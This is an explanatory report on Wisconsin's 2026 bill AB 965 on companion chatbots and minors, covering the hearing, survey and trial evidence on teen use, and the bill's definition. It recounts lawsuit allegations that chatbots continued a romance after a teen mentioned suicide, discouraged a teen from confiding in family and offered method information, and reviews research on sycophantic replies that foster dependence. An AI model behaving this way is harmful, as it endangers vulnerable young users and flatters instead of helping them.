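# Wisconsin's 2026 bill on humanlike AI chatbots and minors

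## What Wisconsin lawmakers heard on 4 February 2026

On 4 February 2026, the Wisconsin State Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology, and AI held a public hearing on Assembly Bill 965 (AB 965). The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to Wisconsin residents under 18 unless the chatbots met six safety conditions. A companion chatbot is, roughly, an AI program that carries on something like a friendship or a romance with its user. Representative Benjamin Franklin, a Republican from De Pere, had introduced the bill on 29 January with twelve other Assembly members, and Senators André Jacque and Romaine Quinn had cosponsored it, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 965* (2026). The bill died on 23 March without a vote.

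California already had a law requiring chatbots to tell minors repeatedly that they are not people, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's account of the hearing, *Wisconsin Bill Would Put Guardrails On Teen Use Of Humanlike AI Chatbots* (2026). CWB Radio's *Wisconsin Lawmakers Circulating a Bill Fining Operators Whose AI Chatbots Encourage Children* (2026) reported that the lawmakers behind the Wisconsin bill said they had modelled it on bipartisan measures in other states.

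### Companion chatbots and general assistants

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a very large number of examples and uses them to produce new text, images or sound. The chatbots at issue in Wisconsin run on large language models, which compose a reply by repeatedly estimating what text should come next. Companion chatbots are designed for conversation itself. The user may choose a character with a name and a temperament, and returns to it day after day. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *Companion chatbots* (2026), such systems generally learn intimate details about their users, and millions of people treat them as friends, mentors or romantic partners.

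A general assistant such as ChatGPT runs on the same kind of model, but people mostly use it for tasks such as drafting a letter, explaining photosynthesis or writing computer code. That distinction has weakened, partly because of memory. A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the company running the chatbot stores notes or old conversations and feeds the relevant parts back to the model when the user returns. Companies add memory to assistants so that users don't have to explain the same project twice, but it also lets an assistant recall a user's break-up and ask about it. Wisconsin Public Radio's report named both ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, as sources of lifelike companions.

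Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a companion chatbot is only a product sold as one or any product that can act as one. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis from June, described companion chatbots as systems that companies market specifically for emotional support, simulated friendship or romance. A law based on that description would exclude a general assistant, even if many teenagers confided in it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), a comparison of state proposals, groups California's existing statute, SB 243, with bills from Florida, Washington, Tennessee and elsewhere that define these systems by their ability to simulate social interaction, regardless of how they are marketed. AB 965 also used a definition based on what the system does, which gave its opponents their best examples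 at the hearing.

### What the bill would have done

According to the official analysis of the Senate version, SB 939, reproduced in BillTrack50's *WI SB939* (2026), the bill covered, with some exceptions, generative AI systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Operators, meaning those who create, control, deploy or run such a chatbot, could not make it available to a child unless safety measures left it "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct, including encouraging self-harm and putting engagement ahead of safety. The bill defined a child as a Wisconsin resident under 18, except a user whom the operator had reasonably determined not to be a child. Until 1 January 2027, the prohibition would have applied only if the operator actually knew the user was a child. The state's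 consumer protection department, or its Department of Justice in consultation with that department, could seek a court order to stop the conduct and a civil forfeiture (a money penalty for a noncriminal violation) of up to $25,000 per violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or the child's parent or guardian, could also sue for compensation and for punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer beyond the amount of the loss.

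### Where a hearing comes in the life of a bill

A public hearing is an early step in Wisconsin's legislative process, and the committee does not vote at it. Before introduction, a bill's authors "circulate" it by sending a memo around the Legislature asking colleagues to sign on, a stage included in the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Legislative Process Overview*. The Wisconsin Legislature's *About the Legislature* calls members of the same house who sign co-authors and members of the other house co-sponsors. On introduction, the bill receives a number and the first of its three readings. The rules require no more than the relating clause, in effect the bill's title, to be read aloud at each reading, according to Kreye's *Legislative Procedure* (2015), a guide from the state's Legislative Reference Bureau.

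House leaders then refer the bill to a committee, which may hold a hearing where experts, lobbyists and members of the public speak. The committee later meets in executive session, where the public generally cannot testify, to vote on amendments and on whether to recommend the bill. A recommended bill can go on the calendar of the full house, which considers amendments at the second reading and votes on passage at the third. The other house repeats the process, starting with its own committee, and both must agree on one text. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*, the governor then has six days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the governor does neither, the bill normally becomes law without a signature. A two-thirds vote in both houses overrides a veto.

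Legislators often introduce identical bills in the two houses, which the WBA Newsroom's *State Legislative Process* calls companion bills. The term is unrelated to companion chatbots. SB 939, the companion of AB 965, reached the Senate on 6 February, two days after the Assembly hearing. Its sponsors included a Democrat, Mark Spreitzer, but the Assembly members on its sponsor list were all Republicans.

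### The case for the bill

Lawmakers at the hearing said they were worried by survey figures on teenagers' use of chatbots. About two thirds of teenagers use chatbots and about 30 percent use them daily, according to Pew Research Center figures reported by Wisconsin Public Radio. These figures cover all chatbot use, including homework, so they indicate how many teenagers a law might protect but not how much harm chatbots do them. As evidence of harm, the bill's authors cited the gravest cases, in which chatbots have allegedly encouraged depressed teenagers to kill themselves.

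Franklin and Jacque had explained their aims to reporters on 29 January. Franklin said that young people rely heavily on what these systems tell them, and that using them had come to resemble a conversation between two people. He mentioned his own son and daughter, who have several devices between them, and said that even good security software leaves children at risk whenever they go online. Jacque said the bill was meant to protect children from unhealthy online content that had led to suicide and other harmful behaviour.

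Franklin and Jacque raised somewhat different concerns. Franklin's was the trust a child can place in a conversational machine, and Jacque's was the material that reaches the child. AB 965 addressed both, somewhat unevenly. Its definition covered chatbots based on the relationship they simulate, while most of its six conditions dealt with what the chatbot might encourage, offer or depict. Anyone judging the bill has to consider the two concerns separately, because a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be a friend can still give a child dangerous advice, and a lonely child can spend their evenings talking to one that never says anything dangerous.

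Representative Lindee Brill, a Republican from Sheboygan Falls, said at the hearing that children and teenagers may form "unhealthy or even dangerous parasocial relationships" with chatbots. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional attachment, such as a television viewer's feeling of closeness to a presenter who has never heard of him. An attachment to a chatbot is harder to recognise as one-sided because the chatbot replies and can bring up what the user told it last week.

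The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that has warned against over-regulating these products, also described how such an attachment might arise in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025). A poorly designed companion tells users whatever they want to hear, which creates a feedback loop and can lead to an unhealthy parasocial relationship. ITIF weighed this against the value of a companion that is available at any hour, including when a vulnerable or lonely person has no friend or relative to talk to. The think tank and the legislator agreed that the danger was possible but differed over whether it justified a law of this kind. That depends on how often the attachment does damage and on what a law would take away from the users who benefit.

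Brill also said that lawmakers did not want to do a parent's job and were trying to give parents tools. AB 965 only partly fit that description. It would have given parents a right to sue after a child came to harm, but the official analysis mentions no way for a parent to approve a chatbot that failed the conditions. Another proposal from the same season, AB 962, would give parents a more active role by having app stores verify ages and requiring parental consent for children to download apps. Jacque promoted it on 11 February in *Protecting children using social media focus of Jacque authored bills passing committee* (2026), an announcement that WisPolitics carried.

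### Brill's own bill

Brill was the first-named author of AB 959, a bill on the legal status of artificial intelligence that the committee heard on the same day as AB 965 (Wisconsin Legislature, *Assembly Bill 959*, 2026). She is not listed as an author of AB 965. The two bills are easy to confuse because they also shared several sponsors, including Jacque and Quinn.

She had also chaired the Speaker's Task Force on Protecting Kids, which Assembly Speaker Robin Vos organised in 2025. The task force held four hearings and studied social media's effects on young people's development and the risks of unsupervised internet access, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Speaker's Task Force on Protecting Kids*. Its work led to bills on phones in schools and on children's internet use, as Spears reported in *Wisconsin lawmakers seek 'bell-to-bell' cell phone ban and internet regulations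 for children* (2026). In an announcement on 11 February, Jacque credited the task force with measures on social media and apps but did not mention AB 965.

AB 959 would have declared that AI systems are not persons and are not conscious, sentient or self-aware. Under the bill, an AI could not own property, serve as a company officer or director, or be anyone's spouse, and its developer or owner would own any assets it generated or managed, according to the local radio station MIX 108 (2026). Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills of this type since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. The commentary opposes such laws, arguing that legislatures cannot settle an open scientific question by statute and that limited legal status might one day help courts hold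 autonomous systems to account. It concedes that the laws change little for now, since AI systems have no legal rights to lose; their main effect is to stop judges from recognising any.

None of those provisions would have changed what a chatbot may say to a fourteen-year-old. Both bills do address responsibility for harm. AB 959 belonged to a group of proposals that deny that an AI can be responsible for a harm, and AB 965 would have held the operator responsible. A legislature could pass either bill without the other. AB 959's Senate companion, SB 932, had its own hearing on 17 February, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *SB 932* (2026).

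### The objections

Kouri Marshall is a government affairs director at Chamber of Progress, a technology-backed policy group that Wisconsin Public Radio describes as liberal. Marshall testified that AB 965 was so broad that it could "criminalize" classroom tools such as a language-learning chatbot or a mathematics tutor that remembers a student's struggles and offers encouragement. Nine months earlier, ITIF had cited much the same product as a benefit, describing "AI companion tutors" that help students without judging them and adapt to each one's pace and way of learning.

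Chamber of Progress also joined technology companies and the conservative Taxpayers Protection Alliance in a letter arguing that the bill could violate the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. The letter said the state should trust parents to supervise their children instead of regulating speech. Critics also said that the requirements for establishing users' ages would be onerous enough to make some companies stop operating in Wisconsin, and that age checks would lead young people to expose more sensitive data.

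The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Coalition Letter re CHAT Act* (2025) had raised the same privacy objection to a federal chatbot bill in September 2025. It cited a 2024 breach at Outabox, a facial-recognition company, that exposed more than one million consumer records, and a security incident at AU10TIX, which verifies identities for Uber, TikTok and other platforms. Chamber of Progress and ITIF were also among the groups behind that letter, according to the R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*. Other organisations lobbied on AB 965 outside the hearing, and the state's lobbying register, *Legislative Efforts* (2026), lists the technology trade group TechNet among the bill's opponents.

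On 5 February, the day after the hearing, Franklin and Representative Joers offered an amendment to the bill.

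## Weighing the evidence that chatbots harm teenagers

Wisconsin Public Radio's report of the hearing included the Pew figures on teenagers' chatbot use and a claim that prolonged interaction with these tools can harm mental health and social development. Both bear on the need for AB 965. The Pew figures are accurate, but only a minority of the teenagers they count use chatbots for conversation or emotional support. The report named no study for the claim about harm, which has some support from research on adults. There is little direct evidence for or against it in minors.

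### What the surveys measured

The figures on use come from a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025). Pew questioned 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, reaching them through parents on a standing panel. Sixty-four percent said they used chatbots and 28 percent said they used them every day, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The panel draws mainly on random samples of home addresses, which is good practice, but only 1.2 percent of the people first approached completed every stage through the survey. Another 449 eligible parents did not let Pew contact their child. Pew adjusted the results for age, race, income and similar traits, but this cannot fully correct for whatever makes a parent refuse.

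Pew asked teenagers whether they ever used "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Teenagers who check their algebra with ChatGPT would answer yes, as would those who talk to a simulated girlfriend on Character.AI. Fifty-nine percent of all teenagers used ChatGPT, and 9 percent used Character.AI, the only one of the six products on Pew's list built around invented characters.

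Pew also asked the same teenagers what they had ever used chatbots for. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 percent had used them for schoolwork, 16 percent for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, so parents' estimates are a poor guide to how many children a law would reach.

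A much higher figure for companion use, also cited in this debate, comes from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for stricter rules. It surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 13 percent used one daily. The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal. It excluded homework helpers but instructed respondents to count ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion.

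The 72 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding, a few months later, that only 64 percent used any chatbot. Robb himself wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the general models behind them, according to Education Week (2025), but he thought the true number was still large. The samples also differed. eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports that 719 of the interviews behind the 72 percent figure came from a random-sample panel and 341 from a nonrandom one.

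The two surveys agree much more closely on specific uses. In the Common Sense survey, 12 percent of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, the same share as in Pew's. Nine percent treated one as a friend or best friend and 8 percent used one for romantic or flirtatious interaction, while 46 percent saw companions as tools or programs. About one in eight is a better starting point than two in three for estimating how many teenagers use chatbots in the way that worried Franklin and Brill.

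That share may be growing. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on interviews with 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 37 percent of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The question was broader than Pew's, and most of these children had such discussions rarely; 13 percent of AI users had them at least weekly. Five percent of all the children said they would turn to a chatbot first about such problems, as did 14 percent of those who often felt lonely.

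### Loneliness and time spent with chatbots

The same survey shows why the claim about mental health is difficult to test. Fifty-four percent of the children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Heavy use may make children lonely, or lonely children may turn to AI for company. A third factor, such as a recent move to a new school, could also produce both. Common Sense Media acknowledged that a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. A randomised trial can, because participants are assigned to groups at random, so the groups start out alike.

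*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults, with a mean age of 39.9, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, the change of season could explain either result.

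People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This finding comes closest to what Wisconsin Public Radio reported about prolonged use. The associations were small, with regression coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness (on a four-point scale) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a five-point scale). More importantly, the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk, so the result has the same weakness as a survey. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the study doesn't show what happens to a teenager who spends whole evenings talking to a chatbot.

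In a later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, as a comparison, one day. Software blocked their access to more than thirty services. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. A drop of that size would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The gap remained two weeks after the experiment ended, among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or in wider psychological wellbeing.

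The participants in that experiment mostly used ChatGPT for work and information. Relationships and personal reflection made up about 3 percent of the conversations they shared. Some said that without ChatGPT they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. If this is how chatbots increase loneliness, a law on humanlike relationships would not address much of the problem, because an impersonal assistant also removes a reason to ask other people for help.

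The longest follow-up study of companion chatbots, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still closely engaged with their chatbots at the second survey reported lower wellbeing, a difference statistically explained mainly by their spending less time with people face to face. But engagement at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing at the second. The link depended on measures of engagement, social contact and wellbeing all taken at the second survey, so unhappiness could have come first. Sixty-three percent of the original group had dropped out, and heavy users were among the most likely to do so. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically but accept that no correction can fully make up for the missing responses.

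Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice for *AI Technology Panic* and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is the opposite of the direction claimed at the hearing. Although the study covered AI in general and products have changed a good deal since, it gives reason to doubt that chatbots cause most of the correlation found in surveys of children.

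*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the research on young people, calls the evidence on mental health and emotional support "urgent and underdeveloped". It cautions that results from adults do not automatically apply to adolescents, but treats greater sensitivity at that age as a reasonable hypothesis. Extrapolating from adults to teenagers is not simple, since older participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were slightly more likely than younger ones to become emotionally dependent.

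### Friendly, neutral and flattering replies

The most useful experiment on minors tested the effect of a chatbot's manner. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Participants read two short conversations in which a pupil complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas in a group project. In one, the chatbot used a relational style, speaking in the first person, saying it cared and promising to be there at any time. In the other, it was polite but plainly a machine, and pointed out that AI has no feelings. The chatbot gave much the same advice in both.

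Among the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67 percent chose the relational chatbot and 14 percent the machine-like one. Parents also preferred the relational chatbot, by 53 percent to 29. The children rated it as more human, likeable and trustworthy, but not significantly more helpful. The largest effect was on emotional closeness, which they rated at 3.6 on a five-point scale for the relational chatbot and 2.8 for the machine-like one.

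Children who preferred the relational style were also more anxious, and their parents reported weaker family relationships. Their anxiety score was 51, against 45 for those who preferred the machine-like style, on a scale where 50 is average and 10 points is one standard deviation. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. A warmer chatbot may therefore appeal most to the children with the fewest people to turn to, although a good youth counsellor would also appeal most to these children.

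The experiment measured first impressions, since none of the children talked to either chatbot for the study, and 27 of the 284 said they wanted to chat with neither. Both the chatbot's and the pupil's lines differed between the conversations. In the relational version, the pupil sounded more upset and thanked the chatbot for listening. Kim and colleagues showed that style affects how close a child feels to a chatbot, but they did not test whether that closeness lasts or causes harm.

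Researchers have tested both questions on adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to intensely eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People at first found the warmer versions more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but this gap shrank to 4 points while attachment grew. Users of the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

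Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a familiar feature of dependence, and 23 percent of the participants showed some form of it. The researchers estimated that one additional person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. But after a month, Kirk and colleagues found no measurable difference in depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection between users of warm and cold versions. Attachment was strongest at a level of warmth not far above that of typical models released in 2025, and the most intense version put people off.

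Flattery is a separate trait. Researchers call it sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and validate whatever they say. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 adults, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who received over-agreeing replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the trait. Sycophancy is a more specific target for legislators than warmth, because a chatbot can be kind to a fourteen-year-old and still tell her she owes her friend an apology.

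### Evidence of benefit

Some users feel better after talking to a companion chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants were less lonely after each daily session than before it. Loneliness also declined over the week in the comparison group, but the chatbot users were clearly less lonely than that group on four of the seven days. This relief may not build up over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily companion use with three weeks of word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users did report a stronger wish to connect with other people after one week and after two, which runs against the fear that a companion takes away the desire for human company.

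Studies of chatbots built for treatment have reported larger improvements. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used such a system. Within ten weeks, depression had fallen by an average of 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, though the researchers classed 57 percent of participants as not responding. The study had no comparison group, and people who seek help at a bad moment often improve anyway. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which develops this kind of system.

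Teenagers report modest benefits. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39 percent of companion users said they had applied a social skill practised with a companion in real life, most often how to start a conversation. Eighty percent spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6 percent spent less. But a third had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, and a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Opponents of AB 965 who cite the benefits have the same problem as its supporters, because the better experiments on both sides tested adults.

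### Three deaths

The gravest evidence comes from lawsuits. Their allegations are one side's account, and the companies dispute responsibility.

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court that October. She alleges that he formed a romantic and sexualised attachment to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that he withdrew from ordinary life as the attachment grew. She also alleges that the chatbot continued the romance after he mentioned suicide, and in their last exchange urged him to come home to it. Character Technologies denied liability and argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Google said it had not designed or run the app. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the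 claims to go forward, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued in September 2025. They allege that she confided in a Character.AI chatbot for months and told it she was thinking of suicide. They say the chatbot offered sympathy and kept the conversation going without directing her to effective help or alerting anyone. They also allege that other characters drew her into sexual exchanges. Character Technologies replied publicly that it takes users' safety seriously and had invested in protections for teenagers. In January 2026, four weeks before the Wisconsin hearing, the company and Google agreed in principle to settle both families' cases, together with several others. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and it means no jury will decide what caused either death.

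Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had used ChatGPT, a general assistant, at first for schoolwork, according to his parents. Their suit against OpenAI, filed in state court in San Francisco in August 2025, alleges that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a note. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. The case had not gone to trial when the Wisconsin committee met.

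But OpenAI had acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. "Prolonged interaction" could therefore be harmful in a second way, apart from any gradual effect on a user's social life. A chatbot that responds properly to a first mention of suicide may respond badly after hundreds of messages.

### What individual cases can establish

A medical case report describes what happened to a single patient, and is often the first warning of a danger. The chatbot cases have an unusual strength because the companies' records preserve the conversations word for word. If the quoted messages are authentic and complete, they prove that a product sold to the general public gave those replies to a child in distress. They can also show which safeguard failed and for how long.

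The records cannot show whether the child would have lived without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a teenager who is already in danger may both confide in a chatbot and come to harm. A handful of cases also cannot show how common such harm is. If 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots, about 64 percent of those who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots had no effect. Cases in which a chatbot persuaded a child to talk to a parent do not lead to lawsuits, so nobody can count them in the same way. Robb and Mann cite Sewell Setzer's death among the evidence that the dangers are "well documented", but his case is evidence that a danger exists, not of how common it is.

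The evidence a legislator needs depends on the rule. A legislator can justify forbidding chatbots to encourage a child's suicide without knowing how often it happens, because a few authentic transcripts show that it does happen and no child loses anything of value under the rule. But restricting chatbots that act like friends would affect every teenager who uses one, including those who find it comforting or merely entertaining. Justifying that restriction requires evidence about the typical user, which lawsuits can't supply.

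### Memory, emotional questions and personal dialogue

AB 965 identified a humanlike relationship by three features, and the British trial tested one of them, memory, almost directly. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations and gave others one that could not. People noticed the difference easily, but memory had no detectable effect on loneliness, emotional health or how engaging they found the model. It made them slightly more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, by 3 points out of 100, compared with 14 for a warm style. Users even had the impression that warm versions without memory were personalised. Memory by itself therefore did little to adults over four weeks, which supports the case for allowing a tutor that remembers a pupil's struggles. Its effects may be larger over a year, or on a child.

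None of these studies tested the effect of unprompted emotional questions separately. The relational chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment asked "Want to talk about it?" only after the pupil had complained of an awful day, and it also expressed concern and promised loyalty. The warm versions in the British trial combined humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. A legislator may reasonably infer that this manner as a whole increases attachment. Singling out the questions is a guess, and it has a drawback, because a responsible adult would also ask an unhappy child how they are feeling.

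The trials partly conflict on personal dialogue. British participants assigned to emotional topics came to rely on the AI about 9 points more than those who discussed politics, and disclosed more about themselves. Their emotional health was worse at the end by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. They did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, which suggests that they had missed a benefit rather than been harmed, although that comparison group was not randomly assigned. In the American trial, Fang and colleagues found that people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Combining an emotional topic with a warm style looked riskier in the British trial, where one additional person showed the dependence pattern for every 11 exposed to both. This gives drafters a stronger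 reason to regulate how a chatbot behaves once a child confides in it than to treat the confiding itself as the hazard.

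## Defining which chatbots the rule covers

AB 965 would have applied only to chatbots that remembered the user, asked about the user's feelings unprompted, and kept up a conversation about the user's own life. Marshall told the committee that the bill was broad enough to cover classroom tools. As worded, it would probably have excluded the maths tutor in his example, though perhaps not the language-learning chatbot. A more serious weakness was that a company could have exempted its chatbot from all six safety conditions, including the one against encouraging self-harm, by removing one of these three features.

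### What the definition required

The official analysis reproduced by BillTrack50 joins the three features with "and", so a chatbot with only two falls outside the bill. The analysis also mentions exceptions but does not list them.

In September 2025, California legislators passed AB 1064, a bill with almost the same definition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected to each part of the definition in a letter asking the governor to veto the bill, and its arguments also apply to Wisconsin's text.

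The part on memory covers a chatbot that retains information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences in order to personalise the interaction and "facilitate ongoing engagement", so a log that a company keeps only for billing would not count. It is less clear whether a chatbot "retains" earlier messages just because they are still available to it within one long conversation. CCIA (2025) assumed that it does, and argued that most chatbots meet this test unless their makers configure them to keep no context. That is a fair description of current products, so the memory test does little to separate companions from other chatbots.

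The questions must be unprompted or unsolicited, must be "emotion-based", and must go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. A companion app that messages a user at bedtime to ask whether they are lonely would qualify, as would an assistant that helps with an essay and then asks, unprompted, how things are at home. If a pupil writes that she feels awful and the chatbot asks why, the question is arguably a direct response.

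CCIA objected that "emotion-based" has no standard meaning. It suggested that a chatbot checking whether the user needs anything would be asking about a desire, and therefore about an emotion. This reading is strained, since a waiter who asks whether a customer wants anything else would also be asking about an emotion. CCIA's stronger example is a chatbot that prompts a child to write in a journal about their mental state, which mental health professionals often recommend. Such a chatbot plainly does ask emotional questions, but it is doubtful that the bill should exempt it, because the condition on self-harm matters most for children who tell a machine about their mental state.

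The last part requires "an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user". CCIA argued that most conversations are personal in the sense of being specific to the user. It added that even if the phrase requires talk about the user's emotional state, most general chatbots will respond when a user raises the subject. The second argument has some force, because a chatbot that answers a teenager's messages about a break-up every night for a week has kept up a personal dialogue, even if the teenager started every conversation. A drafter who wants to exclude that case could limit the definition to chatbots that steer the conversation towards personal matters.

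A court would also have to decide whether the definition's opening words, "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship with a user", add a requirement beyond the three features. It could hold that any chatbot with those features simulates such a relationship, or it could ask separately whether the features amount to one. CCIA treated the relationship as a further requirement in its summary, a reading more favourable to a tutoring chatbot.

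### Five products and the classroom objection

Leaving the exceptions aside, the definition applies to typical versions of five products as follows.

| Product | Remembers in order to personalise | Asks unprompted emotional questions | Keeps up a personal dialogue | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character app | Yes | Yes, in most friendship or romance roles | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant with memory | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if the user confides in it | Depends on how it behaves |
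| Maths tutor that remembers struggles and encourages | Yes | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Language-practice bot | Yes, if it stores past conversations | Often, as practice | Often: family, friends, plans | Possibly |
| Shop's service bot | Perhaps, for past orders | No | No | No |

Marshall's maths tutor meets the memory part of the definition. Its encouragement doesn't meet any part of the definition, because "Well done, try the next one" is not a question and a pupil's trouble with fractions is not obviously a personal matter in the bill's intended sense.

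Marshall would be right only if the tutor did more than he described. It would have to ask about the pupil's feelings unprompted, perhaps by starting each session by asking whether she is still worried about Friday's test. It would also have to carry on a conversation about her personal affairs, or a court would have to count her difficulties at school as personal affairs. The tutor would also have to fall outside all of the bill's exceptions. A real product might meet all these requirements, since nerves can hold a pupil back in mathematics and a good teacher asks about them.

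His argument about the language-learning chatbot was stronger. Someone learning Spanish practises by talking about their family, their weekend and how they felt when their team lost. A chatbot that acts as a conversation partner, remembers last week's answers and asks a follow-up question comes close to meeting the whole definition, even though its purpose is to teach Spanish. Its maker's best defence would be that it simulates a language exercise rather than a relationship.

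The bill's penalties were civil, so offering a covered tutor would not have been a crime, although Marshall's word "criminalize" implied otherwise. A company could have kept offering the tutor to children if it met the six conditions. But a company deciding whether to sell a tutor in Wisconsin would have had to consider that a court might read the definition more broadly than the company did and impose a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation.

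A general assistant is harder to classify because it may do all three things with one teenager and none of them with another, depending largely on how each uses it. The bill defined a companion chatbot by its behaviour towards "a user" but forbade making it available to any child, so an operator might not know that its product was covered until it read the conversations. A cautious operator would treat the whole product as covered, while one that wanted to avoid the bill could switch off memory on minors' accounts. Switching off memory would do little to protect children if memory alone affects them as little as it affected the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

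### From New York to California to Wisconsin

The wording comes from New York's law on "AI companions", which took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700*, part of the state's General Business Law. The law requires covered companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. These duties are modest, so a company unsure whether the definition covers its product can comply anyway at little cost.

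California used the same definition for a much stricter requirement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, had originally covered a wider range of AI products and defined companion chatbots by whether they would "meet a user's social needs". In August, CCIA (2025) objected that a technical-support chatbot could meet that description. It cited a theory that lists affection and "behavioral confirmation" as social needs, and argued that a chatbot could meet the first by replying politely and the second by confirming that the user had followed the right steps. CCIA asked for an exclusion for customer service and task-specific chatbots.

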